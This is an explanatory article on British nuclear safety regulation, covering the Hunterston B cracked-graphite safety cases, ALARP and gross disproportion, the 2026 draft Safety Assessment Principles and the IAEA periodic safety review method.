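Hunterston B, an EDF power station in North Ayrshire, had two gas-cooled reactors. The core of each contained about 3,000 graphite bricks, each 825 millimetres high, connected by keys that fitted into slots. Channels through the graphite held the fuel and 81 control rods, which operators used to adjust the reactor's power and to shut it down. Years of radiation make graphite shrink, and cracks start at the slots. A few cracks do little harm, but a great many could let the core distort until control rods stuck in their channels, especially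 in an earthquake.

Engineers had long expected this cracking. EDF first saw it in 2014, in one of a small number of bricks known to be prone to shrinkage, and then in October 2015 among the ordinary bricks of Reactor 3. In its safety case for that reactor, EDF concluded from its analysis that a core with 700 cracked bricks would still work safely, but it set itself a lower "operational allowance" of 350 to leave a margin.

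In March 2018 EDF inspected Reactor 3 and found that it had passed 350. The Scottish investigative news site The Ferret reported an estimate of 377 in *Safety fears as Hunterston's cracked nuclear reactors start to crumble*. The reactor was still well below 700, but it stayed shut until EDF could produce a new safety case. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) explains that EDF's forecasts had been too low because they did not allow for a cracked brick opening up and cracking its neighbours.

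The inspection also found small pieces of graphite that had broken off, and signs that some bricks might eventually split into three or more parts. The old safety case had not justified running the reactor with either. Debris could partly block the gas that cools the fuel. In ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019), the graphite inspector judged a serious blockage unlikely during a short run, but thought the likelihood very uncertain. The inspector therefore recommended that colleagues assume a frequency of one in 10,000 per year, and so treat a blockage as a fault that the plant must be able to withstand.

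In its new case, EDF claimed that Reactor 3 could run safely for about six more months. It cautiously forecast that 781 bricks would have cracked by the end of that period, a figure it was 99.9% confident the core would not exceed. It then showed that the core would still do its job with 1,331 cracked bricks, and that the gap between the two numbers was large enough. EDF no longer set an operational allowance.

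| Safety case for Reactor 3 | Cracked bricks allowed or forecast | Cracked bricks shown to be tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| In force in March 2018 | 350 (allowance) | 700 |
| August 2020 | 781 (forecast after six months) | 1,331 |
| April 2021 | 947 (forecast after six months) | 1,900 |

The total number of cracked bricks is a crude measure, because a brick with a single crack open by less than six millimetres behaves almost like an intact one. Bricks with two or more full-length cracks distort the core much more. The margin for these bricks in 2020 was wider, with a forecast of 49 against a tolerable level of 300.

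The earthquake analysis was harder. The case had to cover an earthquake of a size expected once in 10,000 years, and while preparing it EDF found two errors that had made its earlier analyses too optimistic. Its model of the core had not properly captured the rocking of the building, and the keys at the ends of the bricks could be up to 45% weaker than EDF had assumed. After correcting both errors, EDF predicted that an earthquake would overload many more keys, and an overloaded key might crack a brick during the earthquake itself.

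ONR's graphite inspector found EDF's first analysis of this problem not thorough enough and pressed for more. EDF then estimated that the earthquake could leave up to 100 more bricks with two or more cracks. Adding the 49 already forecast gave a total of about 150, half the tolerable level.

The inspector also noticed that EDF had not shown a margin beyond 1,331, unlike in its earlier cases. The reactor's safety therefore depended more heavily on the forecast. ONR asked EDF to update the forecast with results from an inspection of Reactor 4 in January 2020, and found that it compared well with one by ONR's own advisers. Twelve of the control rods were extra-flexible and could shut the reactor down on their own, with a nitrogen system to keep it shut down, but EDF's case did not rely on this further reserve.

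ONR used its derived powers under LC22 to let the reactors run for a few months at a time. Reactor 4 went first because its core was about nine months younger and had an estimated 209 cracks. In August 2019 ONR allowed it to run for about four months (ONR, *Hunterston B Reactor 4*, 2019). An independent panel of graphite experts had worked on the problem alongside the inspectors for several years, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy gets go-ahead to restart Hunterston B Reactor 4*. In August 2020 ONR allowed Reactor 3 to run for about six months, after nearly two and a half years out of service, and the following month it gave Reactor 4 about six months more (ONR, 2020).

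Each permission lasted until the core's lifetime energy output reached a set limit, because running the reactor ages the graphite. For Reactor 3 in 2020, the limit was 16.425 terawatt-days. A year at 80% power adds slightly under half a terawatt-day.

In April 2021 ONR agreed to a final operating period of about six months for each reactor, subject to satisfactory inspections. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) gives forecasts of 947 cracked bricks for Reactor 3 and 929 for Reactor 4, against a tolerable level that had risen to 1,900. EDF had revised its model again, with changes that included accounting for friction in the core. It had already announced that it would start removing fuel from both reactors by 7 January 2022.

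In three years, the number of cracked bricks that EDF was prepared to defend as safe rose from 700 to 1,900, while the core got worse. Early on, a local critic, Rita Holmes, had asked in The Ferret whether a new case that allowed far more cracks would be any more reliable than the one that had failed. The figure of 700 was the amount of damage EDF had analysed so far, not the point at which the core became dangerous, and better analysis can justify raising such a figure. But Holmes's suspicion was reasonable, because EDF had missed the spreading cracks, the rocking and the weak keys, and the graphite inspector wrote in 2019 that some of EDF's past predictions had proved "not wholly accurate".

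The short periods are the best answer to Holmes, because if the forecasts were wrong again, the error could grow for only a few months before EDF had to inspect the core and write another case. Later inspections were also reassuring. By April 2021 they had found no bricks with three or more full-length cracks, although the 2020 forecast for Reactor 3 had allowed for nine.

EDF said it had spent more than £125 million investigating the core, according to the news agency NucNet. EDF has also had to make safety cases to address cracking at two other stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, and ONR has assessed those cases in a similar way.

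### How safety cases fail

RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, had a safety case too. It caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review. He reported in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for about 30 years.

ONR reproduces Haddon-Cave's criticisms in its guide because most of them could apply to a reactor. Operators at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft was based, did not know that the original safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it. Haddon-Cave found that companies routinely bought safety cases from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and who wrote long documents partly to justify their invoices. Safety cases described old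 aircraft as designed and ignored their age. Auditors paid more attention to whether people had followed the process than to whether the argument was sound.

Haddon-Cave thought that one article on the subject should be compulsory reading. Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety cases at the University of York, had published it in 2008 under the title "Are Safety Cases Working?", and it lists seven traps:

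- In an "apologetic" case, the authors make excuses for a known defect, because admitting it would mean an expensive redesign.
- In a "document-centric" case, the company sets out to produce a document when it should be producing a convincing argument. Kelly thought this the biggest trap.
- In an "approximation to the truth", the authors smooth over the rough edges, for example by stating that they have dealt with every hazard when the detailed record is less tidy.
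- A "prescriptive" case follows a routine format and parades a lot of detail that never amounts to an argument.
- "Shelf-ware" is a case that nobody opens again.
- An "imbalance of skills" arises when a company has people who can build a case but too few who can attack one.
- The "illusion of pictures" is the false confidence that people get from large, colourful diagrams of claims and evidence.

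The apologetic case is the hardest of these to recognise, because honest cases for old plant look similar. In its case for Hunterston, EDF also argued, in effect, that a component no longer worked as designed but that this was acceptable. An honest case differs in that the evidence could have gone against the company and someone had the power to reject the case. EDF submitted a case for Reactor 3 in June 2019, and an official later told campaigners that it had not reached the point where ONR would have approved it, because some issues were unresolved. The reactor did not restart until 14 months after the submission.

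It is hard to test whether safety cases make plants safer than other kinds of regulation would. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to compare countries usefully, and a country that introduces safety cases often changes its inspectorate and laws at the same time. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or explained how to write one, without examining whether they worked. She saw no real evidence that one type of regulation was better than another. Hunterston is modest evidence for safety cases, since a limit in the company's own case kept a reactor shut long before anyone was in danger. But a fixed limit written by the regulator might also have kept it shut, perhaps permanently and at much lower cost.

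### The push for shorter cases

In its report to the UK government, the Fingleton Taskforce complained that safety cases have grown too long, a complaint close to Kelly's about documents. It partly blamed licensees, who overcomplicate their solutions to avoid a challenge from the regulator. Readers then cannot pick out what matters. Some licensees and regulators hand much of the assessment to consultancies, which weakens the regulator's direct scrutiny, and the consultancies have little reason to keep things simple.

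The Taskforce also found companies guessing at what inspectors wanted. One company said it had decided against a modular manufacturing method that could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it believed the regulator would dislike the change. The regulator told the Taskforce that nobody had asked it about this.

The Taskforce wanted licensees and regulators to "reset" safety cases by March 2026, making them shorter, removing duplication and returning them to the people who operate the plant. It also wanted inspectors to challenge unnecessary complexity. Its diagnosis is plausible and agrees with Haddon-Cave's, but it rests heavily on what companies and officials said in consultation. To let people speak openly, the Taskforce did not cite those responses directly, so outsiders cannot judge how common the problem is.

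ONR's main response so far is the June guide. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, ONR says it wants cases to be practical documents that companies use to run their plants, and presents the guide as a step towards that. But according to the guide's revision note, the standards ONR expects have not fundamentally changed, apart from the new advice on AI. This should reassure anyone who fears a quiet lowering of standards. It also limits what the guide can achieve, because a company that wrote 1,000 pages to be sure of meeting the standard may well do so again under a shorter guide.

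The main danger in simplifying a safety case is that a company will cut the pages that would have revealed a problem. Someone who read only a summary of the Hunterston case would have seen 781 cracked bricks against a tolerable limit of 1,331, and might have thought the margin comfortable. The detailed analysis covered the weak keys and the 100 extra bricks that an earthquake might crack. In the Nimrod case, by contrast, the length of the documents helped to hide what mattered. It is probably best to shorten the top-level reports and keep the supporting evidence available to inspectors.

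The Taskforce's wish to remove "redundant" checks needs similar care, since a second check looks redundant whenever the first has worked. *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025) comments on the Taskforce's interim report and draws on Bishop's long experience of assessing control systems for nuclear plant. Bishop works for Adelard, a consultancy that sells such assessments, but accepted that the Taskforce had made some valid points and that reluctance to challenge the regulator can lead to more complex designs. Bishop also described regulation working well when a design was not accepted because it let a less critical system alter the behaviour of a more critical one. A reviewer can catch such a fault only if the safety case describes how the two systems connect.

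## How safe is safe enough: the test of reasonable practicability

A safety case also has to show that the plant is safe enough. The standard, "so far as is reasonably practicable", comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act, and some licence conditions repeat it. People in the industry usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and ONR treats the two phrases as equivalent.

Even a company whose plant is already very safe must add another safeguard if that is reasonably practicable, but it does not have to remove every risk at any price. The practical question is how much a company must spend to make an unlikely accident even less likely.

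### Weighing risk against cost

English law took its test of reasonable practicability from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. An employer could refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

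This test favours safety, because the company must take a measure even if it would cost somewhat more than the harm it prevents. The 1974 Act also requires the company, if prosecuted, to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its guide for inspectors, reduces the test to two questions: what more could the company do, and why shouldn't it? Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, so a small firm has to meet the same standard as EDF. Lost profit counts as a cost, for example when a station has to shut down while engineers fit new equipment. But if the station was going to shut for maintenance anyway, the company may count only the profit lost on the extra days.

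ONR expects engineers to start with the safest option and work down. The company then has to explain every safeguard it rejects, whereas if it started from the cheapest design, it would tend to explain only the safeguards it added. Removing a hazard is better than controlling it, so a hydraulic fluid that cannot burn is preferable to a flammable one with a good fire alarm.

### Three bands of risk

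The Health and Safety Executive published a framework in 1988 called the Tolerability of Risk, which divides risks into three bands. A later edition of its thinking, from 2001, put the boundaries at these yearly chances of death for one person:

| Band | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 |
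| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

A "tolerable" risk is one that society will live with in return for some benefit, even if the risk is not small. If 10,000 neighbours of a plant each faced the highest tolerable risk for the public, about one of them would die from it each year. Broadly acceptable risks are comparable to those most people take in daily life without much thought, such as travelling by train.

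ONR uses the bands to decide where to direct its inspectors, but they do not determine whether a company is obeying the law. A company that leaves out a cheap and useful safeguard breaks the law even if the risk is broadly acceptable, although ONR would probably not pursue it. Conversely, a company that does everything practicable obeys the law even if the risk is unacceptable. This may be true of the owner of an old waste store, because emptying the store takes years and is itself dangerous. ONR expects a company to stop operating a facility whose risks are intolerable unless there is no safer alternative, which may be the case for a leaking store.

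### The numbers in the Safety Assessment Principles

ONR's Safety Assessment Principles turn the bands into nine numerical targets. Each has an upper figure, the Basic Safety Level, above which the risk is unacceptable. Each also has a lower figure, until now called the Basic Safety Objective, below which the risk is broadly acceptable. Some targets limit the radiation dose that people receive in normal operation, and the rest concern accidents. The main accident figures in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, are:

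| What the figure measures | Upper level, per year | Lower level, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One person's risk of death from accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents giving someone off the site 10 to 100 millisieverts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accidents giving someone off the site over 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

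The average person in Britain receives a radiation dose of 2.6 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources. For accidents that expose people off the site, the limits become ten times stricter each time the dose rises tenfold. The figure for 100 deaths includes people who would die of cancer years later and far away.

A company does not have to calculate its risks in these terms. It can use its own measures, such as core damage frequency, if an inspector can use them to judge how the plant compares with the levels. ONR expects a new plant to meet the upper levels as a minimum. An older plant that exceeds one may keep running only if its owner can show that no practicable improvement is available in the short term. ONR then wants a plan to bring the risk down as quickly as possible. If there is no such plan, inspectors should consider shutting the plant down.

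### Relevant good practice as the usual test

Most decisions about safeguards don't need this arithmetic, because a company that adopts relevant good practice for controlling a hazard has normally done enough. In ONR's guide, a "practice" can be a piece of equipment, a maintenance schedule or a method of analysis. "Good" means good enough to satisfy the law, which is a lower standard than "best". "Relevant" means that the practice suits the circumstances, so a standard for large power reactors may not suit a small research laboratory.

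ONR ranks the sources by how much weight a court would probably give them. Codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved come first, because they have a special legal status. Regulators' published guidance comes next, followed by standards from bodies such as the IAEA and, last, well-established but unwritten practices in an industry.

A company may use methods that differ from relevant good practice, but ONR does not usually accept a lower standard of protection than current good practice gives.

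Established practice helps least when a design is new. ONR then treats whatever practice exists as a starting point and expects the company to argue from first principles. Practice is most useful when a company builds a second plant to an existing design. The company can use the first plant as a template, without reopening every argument about whether a further safeguard was worthwhile, provided the overall risk is low and the company accounts for what it has learned and for differences between the sites. ONR has a strategy for applying this approach at Sizewell C.

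Practice also improves, so the standard rises over time. ONR expects the owner of an old plant to compare it with modern good practice, including standards that did not exist when the plant was built. The owner must look for partial improvements and explain the remaining gaps, but need not rebuild the plant to modern standards.

ONR published a policy on relevant good practice on 30 September 2026 in response to the Fingleton Taskforce. Under the policy, inspectors may look for good practice outside the nuclear sector. According to the announcement that accompanies Wangmo's article, ONR says the policy does not lower standards. Much of the policy restates ONR's existing position, since its October 2025 guide already described good practice as having no legal basis.

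A more important change would be to let companies decide what counts as relevant good practice. Under the 2025 guide, regulators decide this, subject to the courts. The UK government said in its March 2026 plan that companies are responsible for identifying good practice, including from other dangerous industries. ONR's announcement is still about how its inspectors use good practice, so the shift may be smaller than ministers wanted.

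### Putting a price on a safeguard

Where good practice does not settle the matter, a company can support its argument with a cost-benefit analysis. As a formula, the company must adopt a measure unless:

cost > D × Δf × C × T

Here Δf is how much the measure reduces the yearly frequency of an accident, C is the monetary value of the harm the accident would do, and T is the number of years the plant has left to run. Their product is the expected benefit. D, the disproportion factor, is the multiple of that benefit that the cost must exceed to count as grossly disproportionate.

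Suppose that a modification would cut a reactor's core damage frequency from 1 in 10,000 per year to 1 in 100,000, so that Δf is 0.00009. Suppose too that core damage would do £2 billion of harm on average and that the reactor has 20 years left. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real plant. The yearly benefit is 0.00009 × £2 billion, or £180,000, which comes to £3.6 million over 20 years. (This ignores discounting, which would reduce the value of harm avoided in later years.)

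The modification costs £20 million. If D is 10, the threshold is £36 million and the company must do the work, but if D is 3, the threshold is £10.8 million and the company may refuse. The company must do the work if D is above about 5.6.

ONR's guide does not set a value for D, and notes that there is no definitive legal guidance on it. It reports values that John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested at the Sizewell B public inquiry in the 1980s. Locke proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he proposed about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is higher. The 5.6 in this example falls within Locke's range for the public, so two competent engineers could both follow his advice and disagree about whether the law requires the modification.

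The other inputs matter at least as much. An average harm of £2 billion would be right if one core damage accident in 50 cost £100 billion, roughly the scale of Fukushima, and the rest cost little. If the true proportion were one in ten, the average harm would be £10 billion and the benefit would be £18 million. The company would then have to make the modification even if D were two. Nobody has enough experience of reactor accidents to choose confidently between one in 50 and one in ten.

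The company can use T to avoid spending money. With five years left, the benefit falls to £900,000 and the threshold at D = 10 falls to £9 million, so the company may refuse to install the safeguard. If it then extends the plant's life by five years and repeats the calculation, it may refuse again. After four such periods, the plant has run for 20 years without a safeguard that a 20-year calculation would have required. This is a realistic risk because EDF has postponed the closure of its older stations several times. To prevent this, ONR accepts arguments based on a short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away.

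For these reasons, ONR does not let a company rely on cost-benefit analysis alone. A company may not use the analysis to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering, or to reject relevant good practice unless its alternative is at least as good. Most ALARP arguments contain no such analysis, which is sensible because a calculation that depends so heavily on guesses can support almost any decision a company has already made.

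### The dispute over "gross" disproportion

In 2011 the Supreme Court cast doubt on the word "gross". *Baker v Quantum Clothing* concerned textile workers whose hearing was damaged by noisy machines. The leading judgment described Asquith's gross disproportion as an unjustified gloss on the statute, which requires an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable. The outcome did not depend on this remark, so the remark did not overrule *Edwards*.

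If courts adopted the remark, D would presumably fall to around one. In the example above, the company could then refuse any modification costing more than £3.6 million. ONR has not changed its approach, and its 2025 guide still relies on *Edwards* and later rulings.

Both sides have a reasonable case. Parliament wrote "reasonably", and spending ten pounds to prevent one pound's worth of harm is not obviously reasonable. But the company that pays for a safeguard usually also estimates its benefit, and it has an incentive to estimate low. A factor above one offsets some of that bias and allows for harms that are hard to price, such as losing a town to contamination for a generation.

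The government wants to settle the question by defining "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. In March it promised to consult by the summer, to maintain the level of protection for workers and the public, and to finalise any changes before the end of 2026, though that last date looks hard to meet. The promise about protection limits what a definition can do, because a definition would either leave practice roughly as it is or save money by accepting some additional risk. If the law fixed D at three where inspectors had been applying ten, the reactor in the example would go without its modification, and the extra chance of core damage over 20 years would be about one in 550.

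### Whether British practice is too cautious

The Fingleton Taskforce objected less to the legal test than to how people apply it. In a letter introducing the review, which the UK government published in November 2025, Fingleton blamed risk aversion on a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". The Taskforce added that much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial incentive to cut costs or challenge a regulator. It wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define what level of risk is tolerable.

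Stacking margins in safety cases adds to the caution. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles that officials, regulators and companies drew up together, also warns of this. Suppose a risk estimate multiplies five numbers and engineers double each one to be safe. The result is 32 times too high. If the company then applies a disproportion factor of ten, it allows for uncertainty twice, and the hidden allowance is larger than the stated one. Defining D in law would not change this, but using realistic estimates in the calculation and adding the margin once at the end would help.

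Under the principles, ALARP does not mean minimising risk at any cost, and regulators and companies should agree when "enough evidence is enough". One suggested sign is that the remaining risk would be hard to distinguish from everyday risks. The principles impose no new requirements, so their effect depends on whether inspectors and engineers change their habits. ONR welcomed them in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026).

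The Taskforce also complains that ONR may count only the risks and costs of the company's own business. If a reactor stays shut for an extra year while engineers argue about a safeguard, and gas-fired stations burn more fuel to replace it, the calculation leaves out the pollution. ONR wrote in 2025 that it understood considerations such as decarbonisation and "keeping the lights on" to be outside its lawful powers. This complaint seems to be the Taskforce's strongest, because inspectors could not correct the problem however good their judgement. The new statutory powers that the government plans for ONR would correct it, but they would also let a regulator accept a higher risk for the people living near a plant in exchange for benefits that mostly go to others.

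Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study science policy at the University of Sussex, reject the whole programme. They argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the programme rests on assumptions rather than evidence, downplays safety risks, denies trade-offs and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect a less visible motive is to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines.

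Some of this criticism is fair. The Taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so it did not ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. It also said it expected its reforms to improve safety. Removing duplicate paperwork could do that by freeing experts for more useful work, but it is hard to see how requiring fewer safeguards could. The criticism is weaker as a defence of present practice, because even someone who would prefer wind farms should want the engineers at existing reactors to work on the largest risks.

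ONR has largely accepted the Taskforce's diagnosis while denying that reform will reduce safety. In September its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, said that ONR could be more agile and still be "unwavering on safety", as World Nuclear News reported. Finnerty also signed the chief executives' November letter to the Chancellor. Pashby's *Former nuclear chief inspector ‘uncomfortable’ with letter sent to chancellor* (2026) reports that the letter made a former chief nuclear inspector "very uncomfortable". The former inspector did not believe that a regulator could share a purpose with the industry it regulates. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) also asks how much the reforms might weaken regulatory independence.

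That worry applies especially to ALARP. The test leaves so much to judgement that a regulator could relax it considerably without any change to the law, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

### The 2026 revision of the Principles

ONR's draft Principles of July 2026 are shorter than the current edition, which dates from 2014. ONR used AI, with human oversight, to help write the draft. The final version was due in December 2026 but had apparently not appeared in the first days of that month.

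The numerical targets become "risk indicators", and the Basic Safety Objective becomes the "Regulatory Focus Level". Designers of new plants were supposed to aim for the old objective where reasonably practicable. The new level is only a guide for inspectors. If the risk is below it, they should check that the company's estimate is credible and seek no further improvement. The company's legal duty to reduce risk still applies, but ONR will not normally enforce it below that level.

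ONR also proposes to raise several of the lower figures. The new values, which ONR (2026) sets out in its consultation document, all concern radiation doses in normal operation or in the faults that a plant must be designed to withstand:

| Dose | 2014 objective (millisieverts) | 2026 focus level (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, yearly, staff who do not work with radiation | 0.1 | 0.5 |
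| Normal operation, yearly, anyone off the site | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Design faults, person on the site | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Design faults, person off the site | 0.01 | 0.1 |

In March the government had singled out the target of 0.02 millisieverts, calling it overly conservative compared with an average yearly dose of 2.6 millisieverts and saying that it led regulators to impose upgrades with no health benefit. ONR justifies 0.1 millisieverts by citing the doses that people might receive around existing and modern sites and how accurately those doses can be measured.

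The old figure was consistent with the boundary of the broadly acceptable band, unlike the new one. Radiation protection is based on the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small, and the government has said it will keep that assumption. At the usual estimate of about a 5% chance of fatal cancer per 1,000 millisieverts, a yearly dose of 0.02 millisieverts carries a risk of one in a million, which is the boundary of the band. A dose of 0.1 carries a risk of one in 200,000, five times higher. Yet the draft keeps the boundary at one in a million and states that the Regulatory Focus Level marks it.

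An extra 0.1 millisieverts is still about 4% of the dose people receive anyway, and inspectors' time is probably better used elsewhere. But ONR should either move the boundary or explain why the two figures no longer match.

The current Principles include some written specifically for the graphite cores of EDF's gas-cooled stations, among them the cracked reactors discussed in the previous section. The draft also replaces these with general principles on how materials behave. General principles suit a document that has to cover many kinds of reactor, but several stations with graphite cores are still running, and their inspectors will have to rely more on supporting guidance.

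The risk figures may soon change. The government asked a panel of experts to report by June 2026 on how the nuclear sector should apply the three bands. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings in late July and intends to update the risk framework once it has them. It has also not ruled out revising the Principles again after the current revision.

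## What a periodic safety review examines: the IAEA method

A safety case can go out of date while a plant runs normally. Scientists learn more about earthquakes, replacement parts differ slightly from the originals, and the engineers who wrote the first analysis retire. In Britain, the operator therefore compares the whole plant with current standards in the ten-yearly periodic safety review that LC15 requires. Many countries follow the method in the IAEA guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), usually called SSG-25.

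The IAEA regards routine reviews of operation and special reviews after major events as the primary means of ensuring safety. But these mostly deal with one change or one incident at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of many small changes. The periodic review is meant to assess that combined effect. If reviewers find an immediate and significant danger, the company should act at once, without waiting for the review to finish.

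### Agreeing the scope and the standards

The company carries out the review and is solely responsible for it. Before starting, it writes a "basis document" for the regulator to approve. The document sets out what the review will cover, which standards the company will compare its plant with, and how it will rank the problems it finds. Agreeing the ranking method in advance is important because a company that chose it later could pick one that made expensive problems look minor.

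The review covers everything on the licensed site, including waste stores and training simulators, as well as the organisation and its staff. It usually excludes physical security because the details are confidential. The company applies its own country's regulations first, then meets international standards as far as practicable. It also pays special attention to standards from the country where the reactor was designed.

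Foreign standards are particularly useful to countries with small nuclear industries. According to the *Report to the 10th Review Meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025) by ANVS, the Dutch nuclear regulator, the Netherlands has few detailed technical standards of its own. Companies applying for a licence can propose American or German standards if they show that these are consistent with Dutch rules.

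The basis document also sets a cut-off date, after which the reviewers ignore new standards and new information. Without one, they might have to start again each time a standard changed. But the IAEA allows up to three years for a review, so the results are somewhat old when they appear. If researchers published an important finding a month after the cut-off, reviewers would not consider it until the next review, about ten years later, so the company would have to pick it up in its routine checks.

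### The 14 safety factors

The IAEA divides the review into 14 "safety factors" in five groups, because several teams usually work on it in parallel. A country may combine or add factors as long as the review still covers everything.

| Group | Safety factor | What the reviewers ask |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | 1. Plant design | Does the design meet current standards, and do the records describe it correctly? |
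| Plant | 2. Actual condition of equipment | What state is the equipment in, and will it do its job until the next review? |
| Plant | 3. Equipment qualification | Would the equipment still work in the heat, steam, radiation or shaking of an accident? |
| Plant | 4. Ageing | Does the company detect and control ageing before it impairs safety? |
| Safety analysis | 5. Deterministic safety analysis | Does the analysis of specified faults still hold for the plant as it is now? |
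| Safety analysis | 6. Probabilistic safety assessment | Does the risk model represent the plant, and are the calculated risks low enough? |
| Safety analysis | 7. Hazard analysis | Could the plant withstand fires, floods, earthquakes and other hazards, as experts now understand them? |
| Performance and experience | 8. Safety performance | Do the plant's own incidents, failures and radiation doses point to a need for improvement? |
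| Performance and experience | 9. Experience from other plants and research | Has the company learned from other plants and from new research? |
| Management | 10. Organisation, management system and safety culture | Do managers put safety before production and keep enough competent staff? |
| Management | 11. Procedures | Do the written procedures match the plant, and do staff follow them? |
| Management | 12. Human factors | Can staff do what the safety case relies on them to do? |
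| Management | 13. Emergency planning | Could the company and the local authorities cope with an accident? |
| Environment | 14. Radiological impact on the environment | Does the company monitor its radioactive releases and keep them low? |

The methods differ from factor to factor. For plant design, reviewers compare the plant with current standards clause by clause and note where it falls short. For the condition of equipment, they examine maintenance records, walk round the plant and run tests. When they can't inspect equipment, they estimate its condition from similar components elsewhere and assess how much the uncertainty matters.

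To assess safety culture, reviewers may interview people at every level of the company, in which case the IAEA wants behavioural scientists on the team. It also suggests hiring outsiders to review management and human factors, because a company finds it hard to be objective about its own staff.

Most of the work on the plant's own performance and on experience elsewhere should come early, because the other teams need the results. For example, if the plant's records show that one type of valve keeps sticking, the equipment and risk analysis teams both need to know.

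A first review of an old plant can take a lot of work because the reviewers may find that the drawings do not match the plant. Later reviews can concentrate on what has changed, but the reviewers should still check whether the previous review's conclusions hold.

### Strengths and deviations

Reviewers record strengths, where the plant matches current good practice, and deviations, where it falls below current standards, breaches the terms of its licence or does not match its own documents. ONR calls deviations shortfalls.

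The company then puts each deviation into one of three classes:

- It can find no reasonable and practicable improvement. It records why, and looks at the problem again later in case a solution has become available.
- It has found a possible improvement but considers it unnecessary. It records the reason and closes the matter.
- It considers an improvement necessary, and ranks it by its importance for safety.

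The second class needs the closest scrutiny, because the company can close a known deviation without changing anything. The company should justify that choice and seek the regulator's agreement.

The IAEA also defines a strength generously. A plant that only just matches current good practice has a strength, and the IAEA lets strengths in one area compensate for deviations in another. A company could therefore offset a weakness against something it ought to be doing anyway.

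### How the global assessment combines the findings

Once all the teams have finished, the company carries out a "global assessment" of whether the plant as a whole is fit to keep running. Deviations that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together.

Suppose a reactor has no automatic protection against one slow and very unlikely fault, and its safety case relies on an operator to open a cooling valve by hand within 30 minutes. When engineers wrote the case, this took 20 minutes: ten to diagnose the fault, five to reach the valve and five to open it. Ten years later, three teams each find a small deterioration:

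- The team reviewing procedures finds that new checks add five minutes to the diagnosis.
- The team reviewing human factors finds that the night shift is smaller, so it takes five minutes longer to send someone to the valve.
- The team reviewing equipment finds that the valve has become stiff and takes five minutes longer to open.

Each team adds its own five minutes to the original 20, gets 25, and accepts the result. But all three delays would occur on the same night, so the operator would need 35 minutes and open the valve too late. The company can discover this only if someone adds up the findings. For this reason, the IAEA wants the assessment team to include people who did not work on the individual factors, as well as some who did.

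The global assessment can also justify leaving a weakness uncorrected. The IAEA accepts that trained operators with good procedures may make up for missing automatic protection against a slow and very improbable fault, even permanently. This is reasonable only while the operators stay good, and a station can lose its experienced people within a year or two, as Hartlepool's recent history suggests. A company that relies on its staff in this way should check their performance much more often than every ten years.

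The company can use its probabilistic model to compare possible improvements, but the IAEA warns against choosing between them on calculated risk alone. The company should also check by ordinary engineering analysis that the plant still has several independent layers of protection. It then has to justify continuing to run the plant while it makes the improvements, and with any deviations it does not intend to correct.

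### The improvement plan

The company puts the improvements it considers reasonable and practicable into a single plan, with dates. The regulator reviews the company's report, may ask for more improvements, and agrees the timetable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company should stop the operation concerned until it has fixed the problem or put an adequate interim measure in place.

The review officially ends when the improvement plan is final, which may be before the company has built anything. A company can therefore complete a thorough review on time and then fall years behind on the improvements, so the regulator has to track the improvements separately.

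### Why ten years

The IAEA expects several kinds of change to build up over about a decade. Standards, methods of analysis and scientific knowledge improve. The company modifies the plant, and modifications that are harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, several new pumps might each draw only a little power from the emergency generators but together overload them. Equipment ages enough for trends to show, and operators learn more about how it fails. Experienced staff leave and managers reorganise the company. The surroundings change too, perhaps because a developer builds houses or a chemical works nearby.

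The IAEA bases the interval between reviews on international experience rather than a calculation. It argues that with a longer interval, important problems could be found later and the company might lose the people who remember the previous review. The case against a shorter interval is mainly practical. If a company began a three-year review every five years, it would have only two years between reviews to concentrate on improvements.

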